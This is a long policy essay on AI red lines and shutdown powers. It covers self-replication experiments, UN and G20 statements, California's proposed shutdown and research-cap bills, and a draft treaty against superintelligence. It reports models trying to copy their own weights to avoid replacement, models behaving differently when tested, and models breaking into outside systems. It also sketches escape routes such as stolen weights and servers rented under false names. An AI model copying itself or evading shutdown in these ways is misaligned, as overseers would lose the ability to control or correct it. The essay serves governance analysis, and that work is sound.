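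A hypothetical model called Gannet is capable of guiding a novice through making a pathogen but refuses every request to do so. It has crossed a capability line but not a behavioural one. The behavioural line seems fairer while Gannet runs on its developer's computers and the refusals hold. If somebody finds a reliable jailbreak or steals the parameters, only the capability matters. The OECD site's article tries to address this by requiring behavioural limits to survive jailbreaks, which no developer can currently guarantee.

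### What makes a good red line

The World Economic Forum article proposes three criteria for a red line. The prohibited behaviour should be well defined and measurable, a violation should be a severe harm that people clearly recognise as unacceptable, and the line should apply everywhere and at all times. The article admits that some of its nine examples do not meet all three. Defamation law, for instance, differs between countries.

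The ban on AI control of nuclear weapons does very well on the second criterion and fairly well on the third, since the US and Chinese heads of state agreed in 2024 that humans should keep control of the decision to use them. A universal line would also need the agreement of every other nuclear-armed state. The ban is less clear than it seems. Suppose an AI system classifies a radar signal as an attack and recommends a response, and an officer has four minutes to approve it. If the officer approves, a human has formally made the decision, but The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks*, a report on an expert meeting in London, warns that it will always be difficult to verify whether such a person is only rubber-stamping the machine's recommendation.

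Help with weapons of mass destruction is at least as clearly unacceptable, and the biological and chemical weapons conventions already give the ban wide support. But it is hard to measure how much a model helps, because, as the World Economic Forum article points out, the effectiveness of advice depends on what the user intends and already knows. A page of laboratory instructions might be useless to a beginner and redundant for an expert, but decisive for somebody in between. The uplift trials that companies run can reduce this uncertainty, though small trials rarely resolve it.

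Self-replication looks like the best candidate of the three, because copying involves identifiable actions and outcomes. The OECD site's article contrasts it with power seeking, where a regulator would have to tell whether a system is gathering computing power for a harmless task or for itself. Self-replication should therefore be an easy test case for behavioural red lines, and researchers have been running experiments on it since late 2024.

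### Testing the self-replication line

To copy itself in a way that matters, a model has to obtain its own parameters, which for a commercial model are on the developer's protected servers and may take up hundreds of gigabytes. It also needs a powerful enough computer elsewhere, which it would have to rent, steal or persuade someone to provide. It then has to install the parameters there and start the copy, which has to keep running after people notice it.

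In December 2024, researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai announced that two models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, had crossed the self-replication red line. Both models had published parameters, so the researchers could run them on their own machines. They connected each model to software that let it type commands, told the model to replicate itself, and counted a trial as successful if a separate copy was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in five of ten trials and Alibaba's in nine. The models sometimes had to fix unexpected problems, such as missing software.

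The same month, the evaluation group Apollo Research published a quite different experiment. It gave models a goal and let them discover documents saying that the developer would soon replace them, along with a way to reach the server meant for the replacement. In a small share of runs, some models, including OpenAI's o1, tried to copy what they took to be their own parameters onto that server. The files were fake, so the experiment tested whether a model would try to copy itself without permission, not whether it could succeed.

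The UK's AI Security Institute then tested the steps separately with RepliBench, a set of tasks it published in April 2025. The best models could rent computers from cloud providers and extract parameters from weakly protected servers. They struggled to pass identity checks and to set up copies that would survive for long. The institute concluded that the models of the time didn't pose a credible threat of self-replication but were improving quickly. Those models are now well over a year old, so their weaknesses are poor evidence about current models. OpenAI's models managed a related step when they broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, though that isn't the same as copying themselves.

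Whether the Fudan models crossed the line depends mostly on the wording.

| Version of the line | Did the Fudan models cross it? |
|---|---|
| No system should be *able* to copy itself without human approval (Beijing statement, and similarly the Global Call's example) | Arguably yes: a model that can copy itself when somebody asks can do it when nobody has |
| Systems must not autonomously create copies of themselves (World Economic Forum) | Unclear: the models worked alone, but on the researchers' instructions |
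| No system should be able to escape its operator's control and survive elsewhere | No: the parameters were available and the copy stayed on the researchers' machines |

Experts who accept the experiments can therefore still disagree about whether the models crossed the line. Those who think the models crossed it care about the ability to copy, since a better model might later use it without permission. Sceptics reply that copying files and starting a program is ordinary computer work, and that security and the cost of computing power are the real obstacles. The sceptics have the better case about these two models, because nobody had trouble switching off the copies. But security and cost become weaker obstacles as models get better at hacking and earning money. The campaign cites a 2024 Google DeepMind study's forecast that AI might replicate and spread on the internet as early as late 2025,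 with a median estimate of 2027.

The first version, read literally, would have prohibited two widely available models from 2024, although they posed little danger of escaping. The second might apply only after an escape, when people may no longer be able to find all the copies. The third matches the danger most closely, but a regulator would need realistic tests of every step to apply it.

The OECD site's article suggests that policymakers could write a better definition by describing one case that is definitely acceptable and one that is definitely not, then using further cases to narrow the grey area between them. A cloud service that automatically starts more copies of a model when demand is high is clearly acceptable. A model that steals its own parameters, rents a server under a false name and keeps running after its operator tries to shut it down clearly isn't. A coding assistant falls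 in between if a user asks it to install a free chatbot and it chooses its own published parameters. A sensible rule would allow this, because the user controls the computer and can delete the copy. The rule might instead prohibit copying to any machine whose owner hasn't agreed, which is much easier to test than "without authorisation".

Self-improvement, which the Beijing statement includes in the same red line, is harder to define. AI already does much of the work of building new models at Anthropic, but people still approve the projects. If an engineer approves a month of automated research with one click, it's unclear whether that counts as the "human approval and assistance" the statement requires.

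### The Athens Roundtable session

On December 4, 2025, 76 experts from 16 countries met in London to try to turn such concerns into specific red lines. The meeting was a closed session of the Athens Roundtable, an annual conference on AI and the rule of law. The group included people from governments, AI safety institutes, frontier companies, the OECD and UNESCO. According to The Future Society's report, which covers seven areas, its proposals had notable support among participants but not full consensus.

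Some of the proposed lines concern uses. AI should never select or attack human targets without meaningful human control, decide criminal sentences, or monitor people for their political beliefs. Others restrict what developers may build or release:

- a ban on systems that update their own parameters in real time, including "online learning" from new data
- no direct access for advanced models to the hardware they run on, or to large financial and cloud computing services
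- a ban on models that can hide messages to other AI systems inside ordinary-looking text
- no public release of systems that can shift beliefs or create emotional attachments on a scale that threatens many users' autonomy
- no AI answers that could help malicious actors develop chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons

These are more concrete than the Call, so their drawbacks are easier to see. A ban on online learning would rule out models that keep learning after release, which some researchers expect to be the next major design. Coding agents already use cloud computers for their customers, so a literal ban on such access would prohibit ordinary products. A ban on any answer that could help develop a biological weapon would also cover a lot of basic microbiology. The report's bans are probably meant to be narrower, but defining the narrower versions would be most of the work.

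The experts recognized many of these problems. The first obstacle the report lists to controlling self-improvement is that thresholds would be arbitrary. AI systems already help improve other AI systems, and the process is continuous, so any cut-off would be contentious both technically and politically. Another obstacle is that governments and companies could claim a national security exemption, arguing that superficial human oversight is enough and that beating China matters more. The most capable systems are also the most useful to armed forces, so such an exemption could exclude the systems the red line was meant to cover.

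Models that behave differently during tests are a further problem. A model without access to money or hardware might also persuade a person to get them for it. The participants considered technical verification essential and warned that red lines could become purely symbolic without it. One proposal was for governments to set safety requirements and license independent organisations to check models against them. A developer that failed could lose its licence to operate.

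Participants also broadly agreed that it was a mistake to wait for an ambitious treaty. They preferred to harmonise rules gradually through existing coalitions, public purchasing and model laws that countries could adapt. For weapons of mass destruction, several wanted to extend existing treaties to AI through court rulings instead of negotiating a new and possibly weaker one. Gradual harmonisation is probably more realistic than the Call's deadline, but it is unlikely to produce a binding international agreement within a year.

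### Objections and replies

Critics' main complaint is that the call is vague. The term "red line" implies a recognisable event that triggers drastic action, but they argue that most of the campaign's examples include no such event. Governments already use AI for mass surveillance, and some models arguably already help with weapons development. If "AI that facilitates the development of weapons of mass destruction" counts as a red line, so could "AI that threatens many people's jobs", which would be terrible policy. Signatories might discover during negotiations that they had supported different things.

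The campaign's organisers reply that the Call was only a first step, and that its warnings and examples are specific enough to show the intended direction. They argue that a threshold can be useful even if its exact value is arbitrary. For example, the nuclear industry chose a limit such as one serious accident in 10,000 years, but one ten times higher or lower might have worked too. A technical body could write the detailed tests and update them as the science improves.

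The reply about arbitrary limits is good, but the nuclear comparison depends on a quantity engineers can estimate. For AI, negotiators would have to agree on what to measure before they could choose an arbitrary number. It is also fair to ask a campaign with a 15-month deadline to propose at least one finished definition, and self-replication would have been an obvious choice.

Another worry is that governments would draw red lines too early. In 2019, OpenAI delayed the full release of its model GPT-2 because it feared that people would use it to produce disinformation. If governments had then drawn a red line at the abilities of GPT-3, which followed in 2020, they would have banned models that now look weak and fairly harmless. The ban would also have prevented years of useful products and research into how such models fail. A treaty would have made the mistake hard to correct, because many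 countries would have had to agree to change it.

The campaign describes red lines as a way to prevent severe risks "while allowing safe innovation to continue". Its examples mostly support this, since they name specific dangers, such as weapons and uncontrolled copying, instead of a general level of ability. Such red lines probably would not have restricted GPT-3. The objection that red lines would block safe innovation is much stronger against draft treaties that would halt the development of more capable AI. The Chemical Weapons Convention shows how narrower red lines can be kept up to date. It prohibits chemical weapons in general terms and has lists of particular chemicals that its members can update, as they did in 2019 to add the Novichok nerve agents.

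On enforcement, the campaign points to treaties that succeeded despite distrust between rivals. Countries negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention during the Cold War. The body that oversees the Chemical Weapons Convention has verified the destruction of all declared stockpiles, more than 72,000 tonnes. The Mine Ban Treaty went ahead without the largest military powers.

These precedents are less encouraging than they look. The biological convention has no verification body, and the Soviet Union secretly ran a huge weapons programme after joining it. Inspectors can count shells of nerve agent, but copies of an AI model would be hard to track because anyone with access to the file can make one. A coalition without the great powers can stigmatise landmines, but the most advanced AI companies are in the United States and China, so an AI treaty without them would leave out most of the systems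 it was meant to control.

Developers would also have trouble meeting a strict red line even before any inspection. The OECD site's article says they "probably" cannot prove that current language models won't cross a given line. It puts the burden of proof on developers, so those who fail would have to redesign their systems. Applied consistently, this rule could take most of today's leading models off the market. If regulators accepted ordinary test results instead, they would be relying on the same kind of uncertain evidence that company frameworks already use. The article defends the strict version by comparing AI to nuclear power, where operators must demonstrate safety even if they don't yet know how. This position is coherent but much more radical than asking governments to prohibit a few obviously terrible things.

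### What governments have done

The campaign suggested that the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance could consult scientists, companies and civil society, then publish a set of clear and verifiable red lines. The General Assembly had created the dialogue as a forum for governments and others, and it first met in Geneva on July 6 and 7, 2026.

The meeting stayed much more general. Xinhua's *UN chief calls for safe, inclusive AI benefiting all* (2026) reports that UN Secretary-General António Guterres set out four priorities: safety, human rights, capacity and transparency. A UN scientific panel of 40 experts warned in a report that safeguards were failing to keep pace with AI's capabilities. Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026) describes calls for adaptive governance, human rights protections and a smaller digital divide, but no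 list of prohibitions. *综述丨国际社会呼吁构建包容普惠的人工智能治理体系* (王 and 陈, 2026) reports that the dialogue will next meet in New York in May 2027. That is five months after the Call's deadline.

Political support grew in September. The UN's human rights chief, Volker Türk, called for agreed international red lines (Stanciuc, 2026, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*). Two weeks later, leaders and ministers from 20 countries and the European Commission signed *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), a joint statement posted on the Finnish president's website. They asked for mandatory testing before release, independent evaluation and shared reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to explore an institution that could set standards, enable verification and "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed".

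That last request is the closest governments have come to an international capability threshold. It is an intervention trigger, but the intervention is only a meeting, and the statement doesn't specify the thresholds or who would decide that a model had crossed one. A meeting would still be useful, because governments could discuss a dangerous model before its developer announced it publicly. According to *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), 21 countries had joined the statement by the next day. The United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India were not among them.

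That same week, President Trump told the General Assembly that the United States "totally rejects" efforts to build a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI (quoted in Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). The campaign notes that Trump and President Xi had discussed AI guardrails at their summit earlier in the year, so the two countries may still agree on something narrow, as they did on nuclear weapons, though a broad treaty is much less likely.

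In November, governments began working towards later dates. At the end of a special summit on AI safety in Barbados, Guterres asked countries to develop, within a year, a framework for managing AI risks with independent oversight, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). Participants also urged support for an international initiative to keep frontier models under human control.

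A week later, British Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which Britain wants countries to agree on during its G20 presidency in 2027. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) sets out four guardrails. AI should do what people want, and people should be able to tell when it goes wrong and step in. Developers should be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts should be able to check how developers manage those risks. The public should be confident that AI is a force for good and that bad actors can't get hold of it.

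Burnham's "line in the sand" is that humans must always keep control of AI. In the World Economic Forum's terms, this principle is universal and violating it would be clearly unacceptable, but it isn't well defined. The four guardrails don't prohibit any particular use, behaviour or capability. The guardrails on reporting and independent checks could still give negotiators the information they would need to set a precise line later. The Compact may also soon become more specific. Britain's AI Security Institute, which already has tests for self-replication, is due to publish details of proposed international standards before the G20 summit in Miami on December 14 and 15.

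Britain is also putting this agreement ahead of its own AI law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). If the talks stall, Britain could spend 2027 without either. The G20 normally works by consensus and includes both the United States and China, so a compact that satisfied its members would probably be weakly worded. Real prohibitions would require Washington to accept the kind of international control that Trump rejected in September.

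## California's 2026 proposals: shutdown orders and a cap on automated AI research

California may act before the G20 does. On November 18, 2026, Governor Newsom released *AI Safety in 2026 and Beyond*, a report by a state agency and a panel of experts. It recommends giving the state authority to order the shutdown of a dangerous AI system and to cap the computing power that companies use for automated AI research. On December 7, legislators introduced bills that follow the report's recommendations and sometimes go further. None of these proposals is law yet. SB 53, California's current law, requires developers to publish safety frameworks and report incidents, but gives officials no power to stop a model.

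### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during testing. The break-in did much to revive the idea of a shutdown power, and it exposed a gap in reporting. SB 53 gives developers 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if there is an imminent threat, according to the California Assembly's analysis. The law defines these incidents narrowly. Stolen or altered parameters and loss of control count only if someone dies or is injured, and harm from a catastrophic risk counts only if it has actually happened. A model deceiving its developer to get around controls also counts, if this shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. An escape that hurts nobody therefore counts only if it involves such deception.

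*ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan's page on her new bill, says it is unclear whether the Hugging Face attack or any other incident of the past year met the threshold. Much of what the public knows about these incidents comes from voluntary company disclosures.

Europe has a similar problem. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* describes two other OpenAI incidents, one in May involving RubyGems, which distributes software packages, and a June breach of an Australian government health portal. OpenAI didn't report the first to the EU's AI Office and hasn't said whether it reported the second. The Australian government learned of the breach only in September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). At a panel on these failures, Mackenzie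 Arnold of LawAI called for mandatory reporting, power to investigate, and more visibility into the models companies use internally.

Newsom responded in September with an executive order. It revived parts of SB 1047, the bill he vetoed in 2024, according to *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026). SB 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut their models down. A 2025 draft of SB 53 called only for them to disclose whether they could, according to the California Assembly. The new order convened experts, including Gillian Hadfield of Johns Hopkins and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science official, to advise on how companies and the state could shut down a dangerous model before it caused more harm.

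### Finding a dangerous model below the line

The November report recommends treating a model that could cause catastrophic harm as a frontier model even if its training took fewer than 10^26 operations. SB 53 already sets the threshold for catastrophe at more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. It is harder to say who would notice that a small model could cause that much harm.

Suppose a company with 40 employees uses 3 × 10^24 operations to distil a model called Teal from a larger one, and Teal can plan and carry out an attack on a city's water system. Under the proposal, this ability makes Teal a frontier model and brings the company under the law, but the company has no duty to run the tests that would reveal the ability until the law covers it. State-approved auditors would be busy at the large companies. Outside researchers might find the ability, but probably only after Teal's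 release, and discovering it through an attack would be too late.

The state could require a short standard set of tasks from developers well below 10^26, and from anyone who distils a frontier model, then order a full evaluation of the few models with worrying scores. Most small developers would then have about a day's work and wouldn't need a safety department. This screening would miss some dangers, especially if a developer had tuned the model to fail the tasks, but a worrying score would at least give the state a reason to investigate.

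The company also needs to know when its duties start. If they apply from the moment Teal gains the ability, the company could break the law for months without realising it. The EU avoids this when it designates a model, because the duties begin when the Commission informs the developer. California could do the same and impose penalties only after notice.

Bauer-Kahan's bill, AB 1, also relies on compute. Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *RTFB*, a reading of the bill's text, that the bill lowers the model threshold to 10^25 operations. The EU uses the same figure, though in California it would be more than a presumption. The lower threshold covers many more models but still does not cover Teal. If the compute needed for a given ability falls tenfold a year, the change offsets about a year of that decline.

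AB 1 makes a clearer improvement in how it selects companies. Its strictest duties apply to developers that spend more than $100 million a year on frontier AI research, whereas SB 53 uses a threshold of $500 million in revenue. The spending threshold would cover a well-funded laboratory with no revenue, which SB 53 misses. AVERI, a non-profit organisation that promotes outside audits of AI, supported the same change in the November report.

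### The steps from a report to a shutdown

The November report describes a series of increasingly strict interventions. The early steps place little burden on a company, while the last ones could shut down a product or slow the company's research.

| Step | Trigger | What remains unsettled |
|---|---|---|
| Incident report within 48 or 24 hours | A safety incident, under a wider definition than SB 53's | How much a near miss counts |
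| Corrective order, which the company can contest first | A safety problem that officials want fixed | The minimum standards against which to judge it |
| Containment plan, tested by outside auditors | None: a standing duty | What counts as passing the test |
| Immediate shutdown, in force while a court reviews it | An emergency | What makes a situation an emergency, and whether the company must have refused to act |
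| Cap on compute for automated AI research | No specific event or level | When the state would use the power, and how low it could set the cap |

Faster reporting is the easiest step to justify, because a false alarm takes some staff time and officials can't use any of the other powers on an incident they don't know about. AB 1 would require even faster reporting than the November report, within 24 hours for a critical safety incident and within one hour if lives are at imminent risk. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes.

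Corrective orders are for problems that can wait a few days or weeks. If an auditor finds that a company protects its model parameters poorly, officials can order it to fix the problem, but the company can first argue that the protection is adequate. The trigger for these orders will become clearer once the state writes the minimum safety standards that the report also recommends. Until then, officials and a company could disagree about an audit's result and have no standard to judge it by.

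A containment plan has no trigger because the company has to prepare it in advance. The plan would have to cover not only how to turn off a website but also which computers are running the model, which customers have their own copies, and how to cancel the passwords and accounts that an AI agent may have collected. An outside auditor could run an unannounced drill and measure how long the company took, which would be much better evidence than a document saying that a shutdown is possible.

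In the Governor of California's *What they are saying* (2026), a collection of supporters' comments, Charlie Bullock of LawAI notes that the report leaves it to the legislature to decide who selects and pays the auditors. AB 1 addresses selection, but not payment, by having the state assign "embedded evaluators" to large developers. This removes the most obvious conflict of interest, which is a company choosing who evaluates it.

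The shutdown power is the best-known part of the plan, but public descriptions of its trigger differ. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) says the state could order a shutdown "in an emergency". Johnson (2026), in *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases*, reports that it would apply when companies refuse to contain a system that has gone wrong. The difference matters if a company tries to contain its model and fails, because that is an emergency even though the company has not refused. A law that required refusal would make officials wait until the company stopped trying, so the better trigger is a failure to contain the system, whatever the reason.

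AB 1 would let the state's Office of Emergency Services issue emergency orders to contain a critical safety incident or to make a company disclose information about one. Tying the power to an incident is narrower than tying it to an "emergency", provided that "incident" is well defined. The bill widens that definition to include the escapes of summer 2026, so it should cover another incident like the one involving Hugging Face. But it would also let officials use emergency orders when nobody has been hurt, and in those cases an order to disclose information would often be enough.

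### Capping automated research

The last power in the report is a standby authority that the state would use if automated research became too dangerous. Newsom's summary describes the aim as reducing the risk of catastrophic harm, and the danger as an AI model that designs its successor "without human input". If officials treated that description as the trigger, a company could avoid setting it off by having one engineer approve each step. Officials could act earlier, but they would have to decide for themselves when to step in, using the same disputed evidence that METR had at Anthropic.

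SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on December 7 with Attorney General Rob Bonta's support, avoids this problem by applying limits all the time, so no official would have to find that a model had started to improve itself. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* calls these limits "speed limits". According to *Analyzing SB 27* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), the bill covers "very large" developers, which have spent more than $1 billion on frontier AI research in the past 12 months and have trained at least one model with more than 10^25 operations.

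The first limit caps the share of a company's compute that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and AI agents that do research. Suppose the cap is 50%, and a company uses 70 units of compute for research and 30 to serve customers. It can cut research to 50 units, or it can keep all 70 and add 40 units for customers, bringing its total to 140. The cap would be much harder on a laboratory with few customers, which would have to find another use for half its chips.

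Someone also has to decide which computing counts as research. An agent that fixes a fault in a customer product may also improve the software that trains the next model. A company has a reason to label such work as customer service, and an evaluator would need the company's internal records to check the label. According to Mowshowitz, a researcher at OpenAI who posts as Roon supports other parts of SB 27 but worries about proportional caps.

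The second limit makes a company wait a set period after last changing a model's parameters before using the model to automate frontier research. During the wait, the company can still train the model further, test it, sell it, or use it for safety and security. Suppose each model helps build the next one and a generation takes four months. A two-month delay would lengthen each generation to six months, reducing the number of generations a year from three to two. If each generation doubled the speed of research, a year would bring a fourfold increase instead of an eightfold one.

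The delay also gives evaluators time to examine a model before it is used to develop its successor, which a review before public release doesn't guarantee. But a company that updates its newest model every week might restart the delay with each update and never be able to use the model for research unless it froze a version and waited. The bill's supporters may want companies to do this, since a frozen version is easier to test.

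Lifland and colleagues are enthusiastic about SB 27 because it could meaningfully slow AI development. They work at the AI Futures Project, which expects AI to automate AI research soon, and have advised one of the bill's sponsors. Mowshowitz also supports the bill, but writes that a year ago he would have been put off by the risk that it would be implemented badly or too aggressively. Both positions depend heavily on the belief that little time is left. For someone who expects progress to slow by itself, the bill would have real drawbacks and doubtful benefits.

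Other bills in the package go further. KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) describes a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, which would again raise the problem of defining self-improvement. The milder AB 1 adds self-improvement to the catastrophic risks that a developer must assess, and requires the assessment before internal use as well as before release.

### Federal proposals and Anthropic's draft

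Congress also has proposals, including the AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917), an outline for a SAFE AI Act, and the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), which its sponsors updated in November. The July text of the FRONTIER Act gives officials no way to lower its compute threshold, so it would not cover a model like Teal.

Anthropic has also drafted a bill. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. California's report would let officials act first and explain their decision to a court afterwards.

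| Plan | What officials need | When a court gets involved |
|---|---|---|
| California's November report | An emergency | After the shutdown, which stays in force |
| Anthropic's draft | Proof of an imminent catastrophic risk | Before any restriction |
| EU AI Act | A breach of the rules, or a serious systemic risk | After the Commission's decision, if the developer challenges it |
| Commerce Department's letter of June 2026 | A stated national security concern | After the restriction, if somebody sues |

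Anthropic's trigger is harder to meet because "catastrophic" excludes serious but limited harm and "imminent" excludes a danger that is months away. Together, the two words could rule out most uses of the power against automated research, where the worry is about what a later model might do. The draft protects companies well against a careless official, but it protects the public less well against dangers that are hard to prove, as most in this field are until late.

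### One emergency under both plans

Suppose 300 hospitals use a model called Curlew to schedule operations. At 6 p.m. on a Friday, copies of Curlew that its developer is using for internal research break into a power company's network. Assume that officials have the same facts and competence under each plan, so that we compare only the order of events.

| Hours after the break-in | California's plan | Anthropic's draft |
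|---|---|---|
| 4 | The developer notices, closes the accounts involved and thinks it has solved the problem | The same |
| 8 | It reports the incident | The same |
| 12 | The power company finds a second break-in. Officials ask the developer to switch Curlew off. It refuses, because of the hospitals | The same |
| 14 | The state orders a shutdown | Government lawyers collect evidence |
| 15 | Curlew is off, and hospitals use their backup systems | Curlew is running |
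| 22 | The developer prepares its challenge | The government asks a court for an order |
| 28 | Curlew is still off | A judge grants the order after an evening hearing |
| 29 | Curlew is still off | Curlew is off |
| 63 (Monday, 9 a.m.) | A court reviews the shutdown | The developer can ask the court to lift the order |

Curlew runs for 14 more hours under Anthropic's draft, while under California's plan it is off for 48 hours before a judge looks at the evidence. The judge in the right-hand column might refuse, because two break-ins at a power company don't prove that a disaster is close, and a developer's lawyer would point this out.

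The timing of the first report matters more than either difference. The developer here noticed the problem at hour 4 and reported it four hours later. A 24-hour deadline would have let it wait until hour 28, and a 48-hour deadline until hour 52. AB 1's one-hour deadline would have required a report by hour 5, if the company recognised that lives were at risk. Cutting the deadline from 48 hours to one saves 47 hours, more than three times what California saves by acting before a court does.

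The table also assumes that a shutdown works. If Curlew had copied its parameters to a rented computer in another country, switching off the developer's machines would stop the hospitals' scheduling but leave the attacking copy running. Officials would need help from cloud companies and foreign governments to stop the copy. An order to one developer is most useful before any copy gets out.

### Objections and replies

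The plan's weakest point is the vagueness of the word "emergency". Officials could use it against a company they dislike over an embarrassing fault, or be too cautious to act in a real emergency. Vague emergency powers are common, but lawmakers can narrow them. A California health inspector can immediately close a restaurant for an "imminent health hazard", and the owner gets a hearing afterwards. The state's food code ties that phrase to particular dangers, such as food poisoning and infestation. An AI law could similarly limit emergencies to cases where a model is attacking outside systems, has copied its own parameters elsewhere, or is ignoring instructions to stop.

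American courts have let officials order a shutdown before holding a hearing. In *Hodel v. Virginia Surface Mining* (1981), the Supreme Court upheld a law that let officials immediately stop a mine that put the public in imminent danger. The Court noted that the law set fairly specific standards and provided for prompt review. California's plan also provides for prompt review but, as described so far, lacks specific standards. A company that lost its main product under a law that did not define "emergency" would have a decent argument in court.

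Abuse of the shutdown power is a realistic worry after June 2026, when two Anthropic models went offline because of a Commerce Department letter that gave no specific details. Johnson notes that Newsom is widely expected to run for president, and a governor in that position could gain from a public fight with an AI company. Court review helps, but a popular product can lose many customers in the days before a hearing. The legislature could add protection without slowing the first response by requiring written reasons within a few hours, a hearing within a few days, and an automatic end to the order unless a judge extends it.

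The costs of mistakes are very unequal, which is the best argument for acting first. Suppose that 48 hours without Curlew would cost $150 million if it was harmless, and that 14 more hours of a real attack would cost $5 billion. If p is the probability that the attack is real, and courts eventually get every case right, California's plan is cheaper on average when

p × $5 billion > (1 − p) × $150 million.

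This holds whenever p is above about 3%. A judge who required the danger to be more likely than not would refuse to order many shutdowns that were worth it.

The same calculation shows why companies are nervous. If officials acted every time the probability reached 3%, about 97 of every 100 shutdowns at that level would be false alarms. Companies and their customers would bear the losses from all of them, and after a few, officials might lose the public support they would need when the danger was real.

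If a shutdown also led hospitals to cancel operations, and the cost of a false alarm rose to $1.5 billion, the probability needed to justify it would have to be above 23%. Switching off a model becomes harder to justify as more services depend on it. The report's containment plans could address this problem, because a tested plan can separate the dangerous use from the rest. In Curlew's case, the developer might stop all its research agents and cut the commercial version's access to outside networks, while the scheduling continued. Customers could also keep an older model ready. The state would avoid a lot of trouble if its first order in most emergencies was a partial shutdown.

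Critics also complain that rules like these protect the biggest companies from competition. Mowshowitz replies that the bills' meaningful restrictions fall only on frontier companies, which would put OpenAI, Anthropic and Google at a disadvantage. He is right about SB 27, which applies starting at $1 billion in research spending. He is less clearly right about the proposal to cover dangerous small models, because a company like Teal's has far less money for lawyers and tests.

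### From recommendation to law

Some of the legal framework already exists. Newsom has signed SB 813, which sets up a framework for independent organisations that assess AI systems, and AB 1405, which creates a state register of AI auditors. In September he ordered agencies to speed up both. Neither law lets anyone shut down a model. The shutdown power, the research cap and the wider definition of a frontier model all need new legislation.

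The bills are at an early stage, and the session begins in earnest on January 4, 2027, according to White's *California state lawmakers introduce 2027 AI safety bills*. Newsom leaves office that month, but his successor, Xavier Becerra, has promised to put "real shutdown authority into law", in a statement the Governor of California's office included with supporters' comments. SB 27 has the tighter schedule because its limits would start on April 1. Ordinary California bills take effect the following January, so the legislature would normally have to pass SB 27 as an urgency measure, with a two-thirds vote in each house, to meet that date.

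The laws California passes are likely to influence laws elsewhere. Ziosi (2026) argues in *Trust but Verify* that how the state carries out SB 53 will affect AI governance across the United States and abroad, and New York and Illinois have already copied much of that law. Congress could limit California's influence by overriding state laws. Anthropic's draft would override some of them, but the company called that wording "not precise enough" and promised to rewrite it. If Congress passed a version that covered emergency orders, California could lose its shutdown power, and federal officials would have to persuade a judge before using theirs.

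## Draft treaties against superintelligence, and why they return to compute

A shutdown order works only if officials can still switch the system off. They may not be able to switch off a superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. Some campaigners therefore want governments to stop anyone from building one. Bills in the US and Britain would do this, according to Perrigo's *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026).

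Such a ban is a red line stated entirely in words, but the treaty drafts that explain how to enforce one rely mostly on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was an early example, and a much more detailed draft followed in November 2025. The later draft treats limiting capabilities directly as preferable, but its reasons for not doing so are a serious challenge to capability thresholds.

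### The MIRI draft

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) is a Californian non-profit that expects superintelligence to cause human extinction if companies build it with current methods. Its paper *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty of fifteen articles for a coalition led by the United States and China. Article I forbids members from developing or deploying superintelligence, or allowing activities that "materially advance" towards it.

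Article II of the MIRI draft defines superintelligence as AI that could "plan and successfully execute the destruction of humanity". No inspector could apply this definition, since the only conclusive test would be the destruction of humanity. The draft therefore adds that anyone who exceeds its training limits without permission "shall be assumed" to be trying to build superintelligence. The EU's AI Act also infers capability from compute, but it lets developers contest that inference, and the MIRI draft has no procedure for doing so.

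The limits depend on the number of operations in a training run:

- Below 10^22, developers need no permission.
- Between 10^22 and 10^24, they must hand over their code and data for review, use only approved methods, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site.
- Above 10^24, the draft bans training, with possible exceptions for uses such as medicine and self-driving cars.
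- For models that already exist, it bans further training above 10^23.

The ban starts at a tenth of the EU's compute threshold and a hundredth of California's. Crossing either of those thresholds only brings extra duties. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model near the frontier in 2025, took about 3 × 10^24 operations to train, so the ban would have made training it illegal. People could still use existing models.

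To prevent secret training, members would have 120 days to move every group of AI chips with more computing power than 16 H100s, a common Nvidia chip, into declared facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would take a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with a hidden cluster just under the limit could do a little unapproved training but would struggle to reach the banned level. Members would also monitor chip factories, which is feasible because one company, TSMC, makes around 90% of the most advanced logic chips.

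The draft also restricts research into making general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, improving AI chips, and spreading training across many small sites. Members could not fund, teach or publish the prohibited parts. To check compliance, the coalition could interview researchers, track their jobs and place auditors in high-risk organisations. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, so this monitoring is more feasible than it sounds.

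A member accused of cheating would have five days to explain itself. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could then order an inspection within 24 hours, require the member to give up chips, or call for sanctions. The draft allows members, as a last resort, to sabotage or bomb facilities used to work towards superintelligence.

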